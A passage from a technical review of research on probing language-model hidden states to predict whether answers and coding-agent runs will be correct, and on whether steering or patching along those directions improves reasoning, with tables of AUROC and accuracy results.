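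Silva and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, in both directions. The probes for full or partial correctness carried over to new projects with a modest loss, with AUROC falling from 0.71 to 0.84 on the original benchmark to 0.63 to 0.78 on the other. A probe for whether the code parses did not transfer. Nearly all the code in SWE-bench Verified parses, so that benchmark has few failures for a probe to learn from.

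Laguna's probes could also predict the state of the code several steps ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 for the code 25 steps later, and on SWE-bench Pro from 0.82 to 0.65. It then levelled off slightly above chance out to 50 steps. Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent anticipates its later edits. But a probe that detected task difficulty would also level off above chance, because a task's difficulty doesn't change from step to step. Their control, a probe trained on shuffled labels, doesn't rule out this explanation.

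In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used the same runs to separate the two explanations, this time for predicting whether a run would eventually succeed. Both models had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. The researchers probed the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns and compared successful and failed runs of the same task.

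Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. The Laguna data rule out an average of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. Across tasks, Laguna's probes did better than chance, but a baseline using only the number of tokens and turns so far beat them by 0.03 to 0.09. These results for coding agents match what Bulut found in mathematics, where an early probe ranked attempts well across problems but did no better than chance among attempts at the same problem.

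These results are consistent with those from the probes for current code. Ten turns into a run, an agent may have enough information to tell whether the current code works, but there may be no sign yet of how the run will end.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger early predictions in *Doomed from the Start*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. None of the models wrote long reasoning traces, since Qwen3 ran with its thinking mode off. After one round of TextCraft, probes predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for the two Qwen models. In WebShop, Qwen3's AUROC rose from 0.591 after one round to 0.896 after three, while the Llama probe stayed near chance for the first two rounds.

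Ruan and colleagues kept each task's runs together when they split the data, but they still calculated AUROC across runs of different tasks, so task difficulty may account for much of the signal. Each task has four or eight runs, so runs of the same task could be compared. In ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in text, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.764 for the two Qwen models. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate probes for each environment and did not test whether a probe fitted in one environment works in another.

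Failures may also be harder to predict in stronger agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well failures could be predicted in 17 models from behaviour, such as message lengths and errors, rather than from hidden states. Within tasks, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest. The rank correlation between capability and predictability was −0.66. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that results from small models will hold for the best ones.

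### Gaps in the evidence

In none of these experiments did a laboratory test a correctness probe on its own frontier model. Silva and colleagues expect their findings to hold for frontier models but say this has yet to be shown. Chrabąszcz and colleagues cite probes for Google's Gemini, but as an example of safety monitoring rather than of predicting right answers. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models because they have no access to the hidden states.

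The experiments also leave out open-ended writing, where people may disagree about what counts as right. They don't include medical cases either, although MMLU has multiple-choice medical questions.

| Signal | Tasks tested | Results on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on intermediate answers | Mathematics, logic puzzles | Ranking mostly holds across mathematics; calibration often fails on AIME |
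| Probe on the question alone | Mathematics, factual questions, code | Good between sets of factual questions, weaker on mathematics; mathematics to code untested |
| Probe for the model's choice | Multiple choice, tool calls, when to speak | Accuracy falls from MMLU to GPQA |
| Path of hidden states or probe outputs | Mathematics, science, route planning | Large loss from MATH to GSM8K, small loss in reverse |
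| Token or answer entropy | Mathematics, science, agents with tools | Needs no training, but its link to correctness varies by model and dataset |
| Hesitation words | Mathematics, science, visual puzzles | Normal rates vary by model, task and temperature |
| Probe on an agent's hidden states | Coding, shopping, crafting, household tasks | Modest loss between two coding benchmarks; other moves untested |

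## Whether changing the signal changes the reasoning

As Belinkov warned, a probe can decode information that the model never uses. Even if a model uses a correctness signal, editing the signal may not improve the answers. Forcing up a thermostat's temperature reading, for example, switches the heating off and makes the room colder. Similarly, if a model uses a correctness signal to decide when to stop checking, pushing the signal towards "right" could make the model keep its mistakes.

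Lee and colleagues' Countdown model seems to use an internal signal of whether an attempt has solved the problem, because it stopped recognising correct attempts once they disabled three attention heads. Forcing that signal to "solved" would probably just make the model accept wrong attempts.

### Four ways of acting on an error signal

Yuan and colleagues used probes to predict errors from finished solutions and from first steps. They tried four ways of using this signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems. None helped much, and they conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

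They began with steering, which used the formula

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes everything the hidden state has along that direction, and a larger α reverses it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53 to at most 56 percent and fell to 47 percent at α = 8. The 7B model's rose from 60 to at most 64 percent, also at α = 8. Even on 200 problems, gains of 3 or 4 points could be noise.

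The direction may also have been slightly wrong. Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to standardised hidden states, with each entry divided by its standard deviation. Getting the matching direction for the raw states requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry. The simplified code in the paper does not show this step, though the full code may include it.

Next, they sampled several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. These are the results with 12 samples:

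| How the answer was chosen | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice, using the answer key | 88% | 91% |

This test shows that the probe is poor at ranking attempts at the same problem, which fits the earlier within-problem comparison, where the 3B model's probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65. It can't show whether the signal affects the reasoning, because it doesn't change any hidden states.

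In the third test, the models were asked to review their solutions and correct any errors. Reviewing every solution lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in both models. Reviewing only the wrong ones, which requires the answer key, raised it by 1 point. If both figures come from the same retries, the reviews corrected about one answer in 100 and spoiled about four. Even a perfect error signal would have helped little, because the models were bad at revising on request.

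Finally, they took problems that a model got right only some of the time and patched hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. Some patches replaced the new attempt's states, and others blended the two sets of states.

| Edit | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend with 30% from the correct trace | 52% | 20% |
| Blend with 50% from the correct trace | 0% | 7% |
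| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

### What a failed patch can show

Yuan and colleagues treat patching as their strongest evidence because it made the output incoherent, but the blending itself is a likely cause of the damage. Only the 50 percent blend brought accuracy close to zero. Full replacement, which puts in more of the correct trace's state, did less damage and left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged. Two solutions to one problem usually have different text at the same position, so the average of their hidden states may not correspond to any text the model could have produced.

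*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside a network's natural range. In some of its synthetic examples, the edit activates pathways the network doesn't normally use but still produces the behaviour the experimenter expected. So a crude edit can be misleading whether or not it has the expected effect.

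However, the table also shows that subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 points. This result suggests the opposite conclusion, but the samples are probably too small to support either one. All the 7B percentages match whole-number counts out of 15, and all the 3B percentages match counts out of 23. If those were the sample sizes, the 14-point gain amounts to two more problems solved.

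Yuan and colleagues' results show that these particular edits are not a useful way to fix mistakes. The claim that the signal is not causal is stronger. To support it, researchers would need to remove the signal while keeping the text coherent, then check that the model's reasoning continues as before.

### Directions learned within one problem

A probe trained across problems may mostly have learned to tell hard problems from easy ones, and there is no reason to expect moving a hidden state from "hard" towards "easy" to correct a calculation. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem before steering. They sampled 32 traces for each question from four models. Ordinary correctness probes had average AUROCs of 0.68 on GSM8K, 0.66 on MATH and 0.72 on a logic task when they compared traces from different questions,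 but only 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 when they compared traces from the same question. R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K was an exception, with 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them.

They then divided each trace into phases by its relative position and fitted a separate direction for each phase by minimising

−Σ log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))

plus a penalty on large weights. Here s is a linear score, and h⁺ and h⁻ are states from a right and a wrong trace for the same question, at the same phase. The question's difficulty is the same for both states, so it can't help to separate them. During generation, they pushed a state along the direction only when its score fell below a level typical of successful traces.

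He et al. report that this steering changed the outcomes of traces, and they take this as causal evidence that the directions capture something relevant to the reasoning. Sun et al. report modest but consistent gains in accuracy when they intervened only after a classifier had predicted an error. These results suggest that correctness signals can be useful for steering in at least some cases.

They don't establish that the direction represents sound reasoning, however. He and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it, so right and wrong traces may differ partly in whether the model finishes with an answer in the expected format. Steering the model towards doing so would raise the score without improving its calculations.

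### ChainSearch

Testing many edits on a large model takes a lot of compute, because the model must generate new text for each one. Nwadike and colleagues instead trained a model with four layers and 3 million parameters from scratch to play an arithmetic game they call ChainSearch. The model receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. At each step it combines two numbers and replaces them with the result, which must be a positive whole number. It can write BACK to return to an earlier state, and it finishes by writing an expression that should equal the target.

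Suppose the only numbers are 4, 5 and 100, and the target is 120. After 4 × 5 = 20, the model can still reach the target by adding 100. After 4 + 5 = 9, it has 9 and 100, which can make 109, 91 or 900 but not 120, so it has to go back. Every step can therefore be labeled by whether the target is still reachable, without rollouts or a second language model.

Nwadike and colleagues describe these labels as exact, but their own example of a dead end contains a mistake. They say that 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 can't make 425, but 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be only in the example. If it also affects the labels, it weakens the results on reachability, but not those on final answers, because checking a final answer only requires evaluating an expression.

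The trained model's final answer was right 71 percent of the time. Linear probes predicted whether it would be right better than chance early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. By then the trace largely shows whether the model has reached the target, so the late figure is less remarkable. The early signal may again reflect how hard the problem is, since there appears to be only one trace per problem.

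They built steering vectors in three ways:

- They used the weights of a linear probe.
- They subtracted the average state in the negative class, such as wrong traces, from the average in the positive class.
- They froze the model and searched for the vector that, when added to its hidden states, made a right final expression most likely.

They tried these vectors at different tokens, components and strengths, chose the settings on validation problems, and tested each setting on 256 or 512 new ones. In the best result for attention heads, on 256 problems, the optimised vector corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 3 right ones. The difference of averages corrected 5 and spoiled 4. The probe's direction, applied to all 22 available heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering more often within a trace changed more answers, but mainly increased the number spoiled.

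At 71 percent accuracy, the unsteered model would fail on about 74 of 256 problems, so even the best setting fixed few of its failures. The net gain at that setting was 0.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1.4 to 2.9, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The edits did change the length of traces and how often the model wrote BACK.

### What a tiny model can and cannot show

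ChainSearch shows that a direction can predict correctness without being a good one to steer along. One clear example is enough to establish this, and a small model is a good place to find one because its size made it practical for Nwadike and colleagues to test 236 steering conditions.

The experiment can't show that large reasoning models lack a useful steering direction. The model tested plays a single game, which it learned by copying the output of a search program. It has only four layers, so little computation remains after an edit for the edit to affect. A larger model may also have general habits, such as rechecking a step, that steering could strengthen or weaken on many kinds of problem.

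At least one study of language models that write code found a similar result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports directions that detected incorrect code well, with an F1 score of 0.821, but steering fixed 4.04 percent of cases and corrupted 14.66 percent. The paper suggests steering only when the detector predicts an error, which would avoid much of this corruption.

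### Recovering answers from a reasoning chain

Other work seems to show the opposite, that a single hidden state can change a wrong answer into a right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave two chat models each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then copied one hidden state from the reasoning over the state at the last token of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

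Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 percent without it. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one patch made the run without reasoning give the right answer. These included 205 of the 211 problems on which the model's written reasoning had failed.

But "at least one" is an easy standard to meet, because with about 180 tokens of reasoning and 17 layers, each problem allows around 3,000 patches. Identifying the ones that worked also requires the answer key. When Yuan and colleagues used perfect selection among only 12 ordinary samples, they reached 88 to 91 percent on harder problems. In the median failed chain, about 8 percent of patches worked. Successful patches were generally much more common in chains that had ended correctly.

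The content of the patched state matters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7 percent still produced the right answer. It is less clear what the content does, because many successful patches made the model start reasoning again. Patches that led to full written reasoning succeeded 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for those that led to a bare answer. States from the first quarter of the chain also worked best, although the model had done the least reasoning by then.

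In one example, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The original chain left out the number of cats and gave an answer of 6 days. Patching in the state from the word "need", the 13th token of that chain, led the answer-only run to produce a new calculation, 720 ÷ 360 = 2. The patch probably gave the model another attempt that happened to go better, since it seems unlikely that such an early state already contained the solution.

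### Twenty-five tasks, and a direction for each question

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic, dates, spatial puzzles and film recommendations. They labelled each hidden state by whether patching it in had produced the right answer, then trained linear probes to predict the label. The probes' average AUROC on new questions was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

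The probes worked on tasks they weren't trained on, though often weakly. In each model, AUROC was above 0.5 for 587 of the 600 pairs of training and test tasks. It averaged 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen when the two tasks were of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 when they were of different types.

They then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that had worked and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. Before the answer-only run began, they rotated its last hidden state to point in this direction.

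| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Answer only, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Answer only, direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

A direction built for a single question outperformed full reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens, but building it requires knowing the right answer. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the direction is built from states after which the model answered "true", so their average may simply push the model towards that word. The direction for a question whose answer is "false" may likewise push it towards "false", and averaging the directions over the task would cancel these effects.

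This can't be the full explanation on GSM8K, where Llama wrote out short calculations averaging 39 tokens. But when Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed at the answer-only level.

The ChainSearch results may have a similar explanation. Each problem needs a different expression, so a single vector used on all of them can encourage something that helps on many, but it can't contain the specific step each one needs. A probe doesn't have this limitation, because it only has to detect what successful states have in common.

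### Why steering away from reflection can help

Rechecking is much the same on every problem, so one steering vector can plausibly reduce it on all of them. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the paragraphs of reasoning traces by keyword into execution (carrying out a step), reflection (checking) and transition (changing approach). Its steering vector is the average hidden state for execution minus the average for the other two, and it was added at the end of each paragraph.

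| Model and decoding | MATH, unsteered | MATH, steered |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, most probable token | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, random sampling | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, most probable token | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, random sampling | 89.7% | 91.3% |

With random sampling, the smaller model's gain from steering shrank from 11.0 points to 1.7. Sampling alone had raised its accuracy by 12.9 points, more than steering did. A model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck in a loop of rechecking, and Chen and colleagues note that steering prevents this. Escaping loops can't easily explain the whole effect, since steering still raised the 7B model's accuracy on programming problems by 6.6 points with sampling. When Chen and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, to weaken execution, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH fell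 to 65.0 percent.

Another part of the gains probably comes from finishing within the token limit. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues refined the method on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Steering helped much more when the token limit was lower. It raised accuracy from 18.2 to 50.4 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and from 60.8 to 78.4 percent with a limit of 4,096. At the higher limit, it also shortened the average response from 1,547 to 1,008 words.

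They refined the method by choosing better examples of reflection. They took 541 points where keywords indicated reflection or a change of approach, and regenerated the text from each point ten times. At 93.3 percent of these points, the behaviour recurred in fewer than eight of the ten continuations. A vector built from the 36 most reliable points reached 49.6 percent accuracy at the shorter limit, compared with 42.6 percent for a vector built from all the points and about 42.5 percent for vectors built from random sets of 36.

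Steering a model away from reflection can raise accuracy by preventing loops and unfinished traces, without using any information about whether the current answer is right. But the model may then skip a check that would have caught an error. Chen and colleagues found that reducing reflection as far as possible didn't always give the best results.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that if suppressing a behaviour improves answers, optimising a vector directly for correctness should produce the same improvement. Their own optimisation was unlikely to do so, because they trained the vector to make the right expression more likely after a trace the model had already written. This training didn't reward a vector for leading to a shorter or better search.
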